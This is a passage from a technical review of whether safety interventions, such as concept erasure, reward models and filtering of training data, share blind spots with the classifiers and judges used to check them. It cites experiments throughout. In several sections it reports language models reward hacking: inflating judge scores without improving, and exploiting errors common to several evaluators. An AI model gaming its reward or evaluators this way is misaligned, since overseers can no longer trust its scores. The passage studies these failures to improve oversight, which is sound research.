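The average embedding is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for both labels, so LEACE would change nothing. A linear score $b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ averages $b+(w_1+w_2)/2$ for both labels, and a linear classifier fitted with log loss would give every item a probability of 50%. A classifier that can compute $(x_1-x_2)^2$ would be right every time.

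Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers loss rather than accuracy. The linear rule "answer 1 if $x_1+x_2$ is above 0.5" is right in three of the four cases, whereas a constant guess is right in two.

So removal is always relative to a class of detectors. If an eraser guards against a class, a detector fitted from that class will fail to find the attribute because of how the eraser works, and this failure is no evidence about detectors outside the class. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was protected even more narrowly, against one adversary rather than all classifiers of its type. The CLIP test described earlier, which checks whether an image is closer to "nude" or to "properly dressed", also draws a flat boundary through the embeddings, so it would be a poor check on an eraser that had removed linear information about nudity from them.

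### Nonlinear recovery since then

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that a nonlinear classifier could still identify gender from embeddings with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. They then built erasers against nonlinear classifiers with a particular *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two embeddings that determines which curved boundaries a classifier can draw. Each eraser protected against classifiers with its own kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover the gender information it had removed.

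The most striking recent result covers CLIP and three other image encoders. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to remove facial attributes, such as high cheekbones, from embeddings of celebrity photographs. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the ranges across the four encoders, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes:

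| Classifier, after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row had to be 0.5. The second is slightly higher because the guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. An evaluator who stopped at either row would have missed most of the attribute information that remained.

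He and colleagues also found that a nonlinear test can mislead. They imagined a hospital that shares chest X-ray embeddings so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. Tubes are a common treatment for collapsed lungs, so the diagnosis alone predicts them with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best attack on the embeddings scored only 0.804, but the embeddings still revealed more than the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The example covers one pair of attributes, and few of the patients without a collapsed lung had a tube, but it shows that the wrong comparison can hide remaining information as effectively as a weak classifier can.

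The exclusive-or pattern is the extreme case. If the diagnosis and the tube status were independent coin flips, and an embedding recorded only whether they differed, no classifier could recover the tube status from the embedding alone, but anyone who also knew the diagnosis could recover it perfectly.

Better erasers exist. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, matched the whole distribution of embeddings between groups instead of just the average. On short biographies, new nonlinear classifiers then predicted gender with 54.1% accuracy, down from 99.4% before erasure and close to the 53.5% expected from guessing. But accuracy at predicting the person's profession also fell sharply, from 80.0% to 54.1%. With a milder setting, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession.

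Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, did better on the same collection of biographies, keeping about 74% accuracy on profession while accuracy on gender was around 56%. They train an encoder to produce output that is independent of gender, and a decoder to reconstruct the original embedding from that output plus the gender label. If training met both goals perfectly, no classifier could recover gender from the encoder's output and no other information would be lost, but real training only approximates them.

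To check independence, Simai and colleagues use a statistic that looks for any smooth function linking the embeddings to the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that such a statistic has to favour smooth functions because, with limited data, a complicated enough function can appear to link the two even when they are unrelated. TheC class of detectors it covers is therefore much wider than LEACE's, but still limited. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no eraser can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

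Guarding against a slightly wider class of classifiers can also make erasure less effective. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested an extension of LEACE that also removes quadratic information, including the exclusive-or pattern. ConvNeXt, a family of image networks, learned more easily from data edited this way than from data edited with any other erasure method in the study, including LEACE.

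These experiments complicate the hypothesis about shared ancestry, because the classifiers that recovered the attribute read the same embeddings as those that had missed it. Sharing an encoder was therefore not enough to create a blind spot. The classifiers that missed the attribute also shared the removal's adversary, direction or class of boundaries. The successful classifiers had a large advantage over an off-the-shelf detector such as NudeNet, because they learned from labelled examples produced after the removal. An evaluator with human labels for some of the surviving outputs could retrain a detector in the same way, and might not need a new encoder.

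### Whether the trace matters

A trace that a classifier can recover need not affect what a system does. A network may carry information that its later layers ignore, and an embedding that reveals nudity to a classifier is not a nude picture. (Tests on image generators have to establish whether the erased concept can reappear in the pictures.)

Belrose and colleagues found some support for this reply when they erased part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model, one layer at a time. The erasure had little effect on BERT's predictions until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although earlier work had found that linear classifiers recover parts of speech best from earlier layers. How well a classifier could recover parts of speech from a layer was therefore a poor guide to how much BERT used them there.

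Removing only the linear information can also change a model's behaviour greatly. Erasing linear information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Any nonlinear information that remained was not enough to restore the model's original performance.

But a new classifier may use traces of an attribute that an earlier one did not. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of biographies, which a classifier used to identify each person's profession. A measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier was correct fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, and the gap rose again to 0.158. They leave open whether a network trained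 with this kind of erasure would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly instead.

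## Reward models with shared and separate pretraining

Every classifier in the erasure experiments read the same embeddings, so those experiments couldn't show what happens when the detector comes from a different pretraining run. Reward models allow that comparison. Developers usually build them on pretrained language models, so two reward models can learn from the same labels and differ only in their pretraining.

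Interest in this question grew out of work on *over-optimisation*, where a reward model's score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this by replacing human labellers with a "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised answers against a proxy, and compared the proxy and gold scores as they diverged. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about as much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. This design has a perfect standard for judging answers only because the gold model defines what counts as good, so if the proxy shares a blind spot with the gold model, the resulting errors count as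 correct.

Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, split a set of real human preferences into two parts with no overlap and trained a reward model on each. They used one reward model to train a language model and the other to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. The split protects against quirks in one set of labels. However, both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that the gap may therefore understate the problem. Their own experiment varied the pretraining run and kept the labels fixed.

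### Five pretraining runs

Eisenstein's team pretrained 15 copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch: five each with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text that the model read. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks:

- **Summaries of Reddit posts**, with human preferences between summaries.
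- **Dialogue with an assistant**, with human preferences that Bai and colleagues had collected.
- **Factual summaries of news**, where the reward model learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, and they were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, 69.2% and 91.3% on the three tasks. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 percentage points across all sizes, so accuracy gave little basis for choosing between the models.

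### Scoring another model's choice

Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to see how the reward models differed under selection. One reward model picked the best of up to 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. The pick was then scored by that same model, by models from the same pretraining run, and by models from other runs.

With only one candidate, there is nothing to choose, and the reward model making the choice, reward models from the same pretraining run, and reward models from other runs all gave the same average score, 0.673 for summaries at the largest size. With 64 candidates, the model making the choice gave its picks an average of 2.881, models from the same run gave them 2.631, and models from other runs gave them 2.349.

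The table shows the results for both preference tasks at the largest number of candidates. The first two columns give the rise in score from n = 1 as a share of the rise in the chooser's own score. The last two show how often two models picked the same answer out of 16, which would happen 6% of the time by chance.

| Task and model size | Rise confirmed by same run | Rise confirmed by other runs | Same pick, same run | Same pick, other runs |
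|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 94% | 80% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770M | 92% | 74% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3B | 89% | 76% | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 92% | 78% | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 90% | 79% | 58% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 89% | 81% | 55% | 44% |

Two reward models from different runs ranked different answers first out of 16 between 55% and 61% of the time, although they were trained on the same preferences and were about equally accurate.

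The first two columns also show how much a checker misses when it comes from the same pretraining run as the chooser. For 3-billion-parameter summary models, checkers from other runs did not confirm 24% of the chooser's reported rise, while checkers from the same run left only 11% unconfirmed. Across the six rows, same-run checkers detected between 27% and 59% of the unconfirmed excess that checkers from other runs detected.

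This is close to the crossed comparison proposed earlier for interventions and detectors, because every run is both chooser and checker. The gap between related and unrelated checkers appears only after selection, which matches the second part of the hypothesis.

The percentages can be read as estimates of the correlation between two models' scores. Suppose the two models' scores for the candidate answers to a prompt follow a joint bell curve, with equal spread and a correlation of $r$. If the first model picks an answer that it scores $x$ above average, the second will on average score that answer $rx$ above average. The share of the rise that the second model confirms therefore estimates $r$, and should be about the same for any number of candidates. The results fit this prediction. For the largest summary models, other runs confirmed 76% of the rise with both two and 64 candidates, and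 in the other five rows the share fell by less than four points.

On this reading, about 76% of the variation in a large summary model's scores is common to all the runs, 13% is shared only by models from the same run, and 11% is specific to a single fine-tuning. The 76% combines real quality with any errors common to every run, and Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two.

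The experiments with panels of reward models suggest that the 13% is not real quality. It could be real quality if each run had learned to recognise something that the others overlooked, in which case the related checkers would be right and the unrelated ones too harsh.

Eisenstein and colleagues correctly report that the gap in agreement between related and unrelated checkers doesn't disappear as models get larger, but for dialogue it shrank from 14 percentage points at the smallest size to 8 at the largest. For summaries it rose from 15 points to 19, then fell to 13. In both tasks, models from the same pretraining run agreed less as they grew, while agreement between runs changed little. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so these results are a weak guide to the size of the effect today.

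Eisenstein's team sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals while training a language model against a reward model, then compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as training continued, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed less than those from the same run.

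### Panels from one run and from several

In 2022, Gleave and Irving found little benefit from panels of reward models, and suspected the reason was that all the members came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation by building some panels of five reward models from a single pretraining run and others from five separate runs. They measured each panel's *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the answer the panel picked above one from the original language model.

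| Win rate, 3B reward models | One model | Panel from one run | Panel from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

These panels averaged their members' scores, and the panel from five runs did better than the panel from a single run at all three sizes on both tasks. If the variation specific to a run mostly reflected real quality, averaging it away should have made the picks worse. The result suggests that much of this variation is error, which a panel from a single run can't average out.

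Separate pretraining runs helped most when the reward model was weak and optimisation was strong. With the smallest dialogue reward models and a light penalty, T5-XXL gave the language model an average score of −0.35 after training against one reward model, 0.04 after training against a panel from one pretraining run, and 1.22 with a panel from five. With the largest summary reward models and the lightest penalty, the corresponding scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so separate runs added almost nothing over a single run.

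### Errors that every run made

Language models trained against these panels still found ways to score well without improving. Eisenstein's team identified several by comparing the outputs with the original preference data:

- In dialogue, about half of the replies became lists, compared with roughly 8% of those in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
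- Factual summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

The reward models from all five runs encouraged these changes, so averaging their scores did not prevent this common-mode error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

The labels may explain some of this. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. But lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so a simple association in the labels can't explain why the reward models favoured them. The cause might be something subtler in the labels, or something all the runs shared, such as their architecture or pretraining text.

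All 15 pretraining runs used the same training objective and the same corpus of web pages, C4. Even reward models from separate runs therefore had much in common, and reward models from unrelated developers might disagree more. Any error that all the runs learned from C4 counts as agreement in the first table. The measured effect of sharing a run probably underestimates the effect of shared pretraining in general.

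Eisenstein and colleagues were also concerned that their own evaluator, T5-XXL, might make the same mistakes as the smaller reward models, because it was trained on the same preferences. They added a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 compared each pair of answers eight times in each order, and the majority decided the winner.

Panels beat single reward models under both evaluators. But PaLM 2's evaluations showed more over-optimisation in the language models that had moved furthest from their starting point, and its win rates fell where T5-XXL's scores looked better. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can overestimate performance when it shares preference data with the reward model used for training. This is good evidence that using a related evaluator can hide a failure, but it doesn't isolate the labels as the cause,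 because T5-XXL also shared an architecture and a pretraining corpus with the smaller models. PaLM 2's judgments also aren't human judgments, and they may contain errors.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers today often start from public models made by different companies, which differ far more than five random seeds do. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had each reward model score a large set of one-word answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions were about the best thing and half were about the worst.

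Psychologists have compiled lists of words about *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

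Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models on which the reward models were built. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively more probability to agency words as answers, and Gemma 2 2B gave relatively more to communion words. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so the difference existed before anybody trained a reward model.

They also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose someone trains a model $\pi_1$ to maximise a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best resulting model $\pi_2$ multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

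$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\propto \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Taking logarithms recovers the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt, as $\log\pi_2(y\mid x)-\log\pi_1(y\mid x)$. For any two language models, even if neither came from the other, the same calculation gives the reward that would have turned the first into the second.

The raw difference can be huge for nonsense words that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

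$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p).$$

To check this measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten. They then applied it to the hypothetical change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. "Freedom" had the highest reward, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

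The ten public reward models had different developers and training data, which could have explained some of the original result. So Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and data for both. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. With a second dataset, they varied the number of preferences from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the gap.

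Training on more preference data didn't always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and still differed from the Llama models after 100,000 preferences. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities. Christian and colleagues trained their own models by adjusting a small set of added weights, which may also preserve more of the base model's preferences than full retraining would.

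These experiments show convincingly that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining. They don't directly show shared blind spots, since neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. They also used single words, and didn't test what happens when an answer is optimised against one reward model and checked with another. But this inheritance could make two reward models with the same base overrate the same answers.

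### Separating the base model from the training data

Benchmarks of reward models can hide this dependence because many entries are built on the same family of base models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 used Llama 3 models. Replacing Llama with the best base model of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%.

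For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, varying the base model and the preference data separately. They had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, then compared the rankings. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives slightly but significantly higher than other reward models did. The difference remained when the team compared only reward models with the same training data. Reward models also favoured answers from Tulu, an open language model, more when their preference data included Tulu's answers.

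A related reward model can nevertheless be the better choice for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu, which began with an average score of 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. These are the results for the nine good reward models that shared Tulu's lineage and its training prompts, and for three built on a different descendant of Llama 3.1:

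| | Tulu-based reward models | Llama Instruct-based reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on RewardBench 2 | 49.8–68.7 | 69.4–72.9 |
| Tasks, using best of 16 | 48.0–53.8 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tasks, after training Tulu | 59.5–60.7 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models less closely related to the language model being trained scored higher on the benchmark and picked better answers, but were much worse for training. Malik and colleagues found no such penalty for best-of-n. This finding is about how a reward model relates to the language model it trains, not how it relates to a detector. But it gives developers a practical reason to keep their training tools in one lineage, so they may end up with a related detector unless they deliberately look elsewhere.

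Not every error depends on the base model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three came from Skywork and shared a training pipeline but had different bases. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had the same Llama base as one of Skywork's. The table compares three of the five on two faults: agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right, and poor calibration. Calibration is measured by how well a reward model's preference for confident wording tracks whether the answer is correct (higher is better).

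| Reward model | Agrees with the user's wrong answer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama base | 31% | 0.35 |
| Ai2, Llama base | 58% | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen base | 24% | 0.18 |

The two Skywork models are more alike on the first fault, and the two Llama models are more alike on the second. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the base model alone is not enough to judge how related two reward models are.

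All five reward models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". The fifth model was older and had a different architecture, DeBERTa, so a recent shared base model can't fully explain these faults. All five may have learned this bias from people's preference for confident answers.

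Fein and colleagues also measured whether rewards rise for text that resembles a particular language model's writing. The correlations were real but weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value and reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They account for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

### Checking with a different model family

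Researchers now often train against one judge model and check the result with a stronger one from another developer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs this check every 20 training steps and treats a growing gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of reward hacking, while acknowledging that the stronger judge is not ground truth. A fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow or hide its growth. But if both judges have the same weakness and training gradually exploits it, their scores will rise together and a growing gap may never appear.

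In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models trained against ordinary Qwen judges showed severe reward hacking when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked them. When the Qwen judges reasoned before scoring, scores from both Qwen and gpt-oss-120b rose. This could mean that the answers improved, or that the language models had found a weakness common to both judges.

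*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using school mathematics problems with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B solved the problems and judged its own solutions, and its verdicts served as the training reward. In three of five training runs, the share of solutions the judge passed rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that were correct didn't change significantly. The judge accepted 75% to 82% of wrong solutions, up from 54%.

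A Qwen judge not used in training then marked the same solutions. The share of wrong solutions it accepted also rose, from 35% to 62% and 64% in the two affected runs reported. Its increase of 27 to 29 points compares with 21 to 28 for the Gemma judge. The first part of the hypothesis holds for both judges, but the second part fails because the judge from another family deteriorated at least as much as the one used in training.

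Changing the procedure did help. When the Qwen judge had to solve each problem before it saw the proposed solution, it accepted only 0.5% and 1.0% of the wrong solutions. The errors seem to have come from reading a persuasive solution first, which both judges did, so switching to another model family did not remove the cause.

Averaging verdicts from several model families can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on the average verdict of four evaluators: Qwen itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Training was smoother than with a single evaluator, but it still collapsed late in the run, when the model began using patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. This extends Eisenstein's result about shared errors from five runs of one model to four separately developed models.

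### Applying the results to safety classifiers

The closest parallel is best-of-n sampling with a toxicity classifier, in which a developer samples several replies and keeps the one the classifier rates least toxic. If a second classifier fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the first is then used to certify the result, Eisenstein's experiment gives good reason to expect it to underestimate the toxicity.

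Most safety filters select much less strongly. They might block only the worst 1% of outputs, which changes the average far less than choosing the best of 64. In Eisenstein's largest summary models, the difference between checkers from the same run and from other runs was 0.09 with two candidates and 0.28 with 64. The average effect of a light filter could be smaller still. But safety depends on the rare harmful outputs that get through, and average scores don't measure how often two classifiers miss the same one.

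Of Eisenstein's three tasks, the factual summaries most resemble safety classification, because the reward model learned a single property from individually labelled examples. Panels improved results only slightly on that task, and it made little difference whether their members came from one pretraining run or five. Eisenstein and colleagues think all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy, saying less. A toxicity classifier could have a similar problem if every version learned to rely on the same offensive words. In that case, a different pretraining run wouldn't help much, and different labels or human checks would be more useful.

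The base model can still matter for judgements about safety. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick the appropriate response to potentially harmful requests. With the same combined training data, their best model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 79.8%, compared with 89.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 89.8% for Tulu, a Llama descendant. These scores measure how often the models were wrong, but not whether they were wrong about the same requests.

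Tests of whether judges favour their own model family in safety judgements have had mixed results. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether Claude and GPT judges were more lenient toward reward hacking by agents from their own families, across 1,258 runs. The estimated effects were −0.82 and +2.51 percentage points, and both confidence intervals included zero. These studies vary the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the output, so they can't show whether a detector shares a filter's errors.

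The reward model results transfer least well to interventions that edit a model's weights without using a classifier's score. ESD, for instance, can erase nudity from an image generator without selecting for images that a detector rates as clean. Reward model experiments therefore provide little evidence about how likely ESD is to share a blind spot with a detector.

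## Image generators trained on data that a safety classifier has filtered

Unlike ESD, filtering training data depends on a classifier's output. Developers run a safety classifier over the training pictures and delete those it flags, much as others filter text by toxicity score. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which the same classifier, LlavaGuard, labelled the training pictures and scored the results, so the intervention and its detector were as closely related as they can be. Several of the researchers had also developed LlavaGuard.

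The team collected 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a language model that can read images, checked each one against a written policy with nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. It flagged 96,000 pictures (1.2%). The team then trained the same generator, PRX, from scratch once on each of seven versions of the collection, duplicating flagged pictures in some versions to raise the unsafe share. Each trained generator made 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

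| Training pictures | Flagged share of training set | Flagged share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

The share of flagged pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 flagged pictures, the rate of unsafe outputs was 26.2% for a collection of 1 million pictures and 20.6% for one of 7.9 million. Nearly all the unsafe outputs came from adversarial prompts. On harmless prompts, LlavaGuard flagged about 1% of outputs from each generator.

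Deleting every flagged picture from the training data therefore reduced flagged outputs by only about a fifth. LlavaGuard still flagged one output in six, so the model used for filtering could also detect that the filtering had failed. Its blind spot can't cover everything the filter left behind, because it would then have flagged almost no outputs. But this result doesn't show how many other unsafe outputs LlavaGuard missed.

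### What 0% means

A training set in which LlavaGuard flags 0% of the pictures may still contain unsafe ones. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) tested the classifier on images labelled by people. It caught 91.4% of the unsafe images, and 88.0% of those it flagged were unsafe. If it caught the same share of unsafe training pictures, it missed at most about 9,000, or 0.1% of the collection. But the test images came from a psychology database and web searches, so the classifier may not catch the same share of unsafe generated pictures.

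Friedrich's team also ran three other classifiers on the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed: Google's ShieldGemma 2, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision and the Safety Checker released with Stable Diffusion. Of these pictures, 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the three classifiers, and 0.1% by all three. The team then trained a generator only on pictures that all four classifiers had passed. LlavaGuard still flagged 13.6% of the generator's outputs.

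Friedrich and colleagues argue that 1.0% is far too little to explain an output rate of 13% to 23%, but their own experiment weakens that argument. A flagged share of 1.2% raised the output rate by four percentage points. The first unsafe pictures also seem to have the largest effect. On a smaller set of prompts, the rate was 15.6% with no flagged pictures, 18.4% with 0.6% and 20.0% with 1.2%. A hidden 1% could plausibly account for several points of the remaining rate, though probably not all of it.

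The four-judge filter was also less strict than it sounds. It discarded 14.7% of the pictures LlavaGuard had passed, but Llama Guard alone had flagged at least three-quarters of those, and there are good reasons to doubt its verdicts here. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*) designed it to moderate conversations about images, not images on their own. When Helff and colleagues ran it on their human-labelled test, it caught 0.56% of the unsafe images. In the new experiment, it flagged 12.8% of the original training pictures but only 9.2% of the outputs from the 0% generator. A working detector of unsafe images would probably have flagged a larger share of those outputs, since nine in ten came from adversarial prompts.

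It's also unclear whether the stricter filter helped at all. Friedrich's team repeated the 0% and 1.2% conditions with five random seeds for training and five for generation. The flagged rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the 0% generators and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the 1.2% generators. The ranges don't overlap, so ordinary filtering seems to have a real effect. But the drop from 16.6% to 13.6% is well within the spread of the 0% generators. A second comparison, with 769,000 pictures in each training set, gave a smaller drop, from 15.3% to 13.8%. (The seed results may contain a copying error. In both conditions, the figures for the first training seed are identical to those for the first generation seed, so there may be fewer than 25 separate measurements.)

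### The encoders behind the four judges

Friedrich and colleagues describe the four judges as independent, but their image encoders come from two families:

- **LlavaGuard** is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-OneVision. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, gave that model an encoder called SigLIP.
- **ShieldGemma 2** is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, which also uses a version of SigLIP, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). SigLIP's training method is a variation on CLIP's.
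- **Llama Guard 3 Vision** is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes that model's image encoder as CLIP-pretrained, which may refer to the method rather than to OpenAI's weights.
- **The Safety Checker** has OpenAI's CLIP as its parent model, according to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*.

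The classifiers' training labels come from more varied sources. LlavaGuard was trained on safety ratings from human annotators, ShieldGemma 2 on ratings from Google's Gemini, and Llama Guard on ratings from both people and Llama 3.1.

The supplement to *No Safe Dose* gives all four judges' scores for generators with three different text encoders. The main experiment uses T5-Gemma. The other two are CLIP and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to break the links between unsafe words and unsafe images. Each cell shows the share of outputs flagged, first with the unfiltered training set and then with the set filtered by LlavaGuard.

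| Judge (image encoder) | T5-Gemma | CLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (SigLIP) | 20.6% → 16.6% | 18.5% → 14.7% | 13.0% → 9.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 (SigLIP) | 22.9% → 19.3% | 20.7% → 17.2% | 14.4% → 11.1% |
| Llama Guard (CLIP-pretrained) | 11.0% → 9.2% | 10.2% → 7.7% | 6.2% → 3.9% |
| Safety Checker (CLIP) | 12.0% → 9.2% | 11.8% → 9.2% | 7.9% → 5.9% |

The judges' rankings agree well. All four gave the filtered generator a lower rate than the unfiltered one with every text encoder, and SafeCLIP the lowest rates. In the main experiment, they also rated outputs less safe as the flagged share of the training set rose from 0% to 1.2% and 5%.

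The judges' rates differ by a factor of two, and the two SigLIP judges give the higher rates. The judges also detect different things, so the encoder may not be the only reason for the gap. The Safety Checker mainly detects sexual content, and *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that collected prompts leading to unsafe images, found that the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people marked as unsafe.

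### Whether the filter flattered its own classifier

These scores allow a rough test of the second part of the hypothesis. If filtering with LlavaGuard left behind the kinds of unsafe content it tends to miss, LlavaGuard's count should fall by a larger percentage than the other judges' counts. Random misses wouldn't affect this comparison.

LlavaGuard's count fell by 19% with T5-Gemma, 21% with CLIP and 26% with SafeCLIP, compared with average falls of 18%, 21% and 28% for the other three judges. LlavaGuard's count fell by three or four percentage points more than ShieldGemma's each time, but a shared encoder wouldn't produce this pattern, because ShieldGemma is the judge with the same type of encoder as LlavaGuard.

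This is fairly good evidence that filtering didn't make the count from the filter's own classifier look much better than the counts from the others. All four classifiers scored the same pictures, so differences between training runs largely cancel out. But the classifiers may have different false positive rates, which would distort the comparison. The test also can't detect unsafe content that all four miss.

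One reason for the result may be that filtering training data only weakly favors outputs that the classifier misjudges. LlavaGuard decided which pictures the generator learned from, but nobody selected the generator's outputs for passing LlavaGuard's check. The reward models in the previous section chose among finished answers, so any answer they overrated could be selected directly.

SafeCLIP offers another comparison because it comes from the same CLIP model as the Safety Checker. With filtered training data, replacing ordinary CLIP with SafeCLIP reduced the Safety Checker's count by 36% and both SigLIP judges' counts by 35%. With unfiltered data, the reductions were 33% and 30%. The shared origin might have slightly inflated the apparent improvement, but the difference is only one to three percentage points. Llama Guard's count fell more, by 49% with filtered data and 39% with unfiltered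 data, which would also fit a CLIP connection if Llama Guard's verdicts were more trustworthy.

### Unsafe pictures from safe parts

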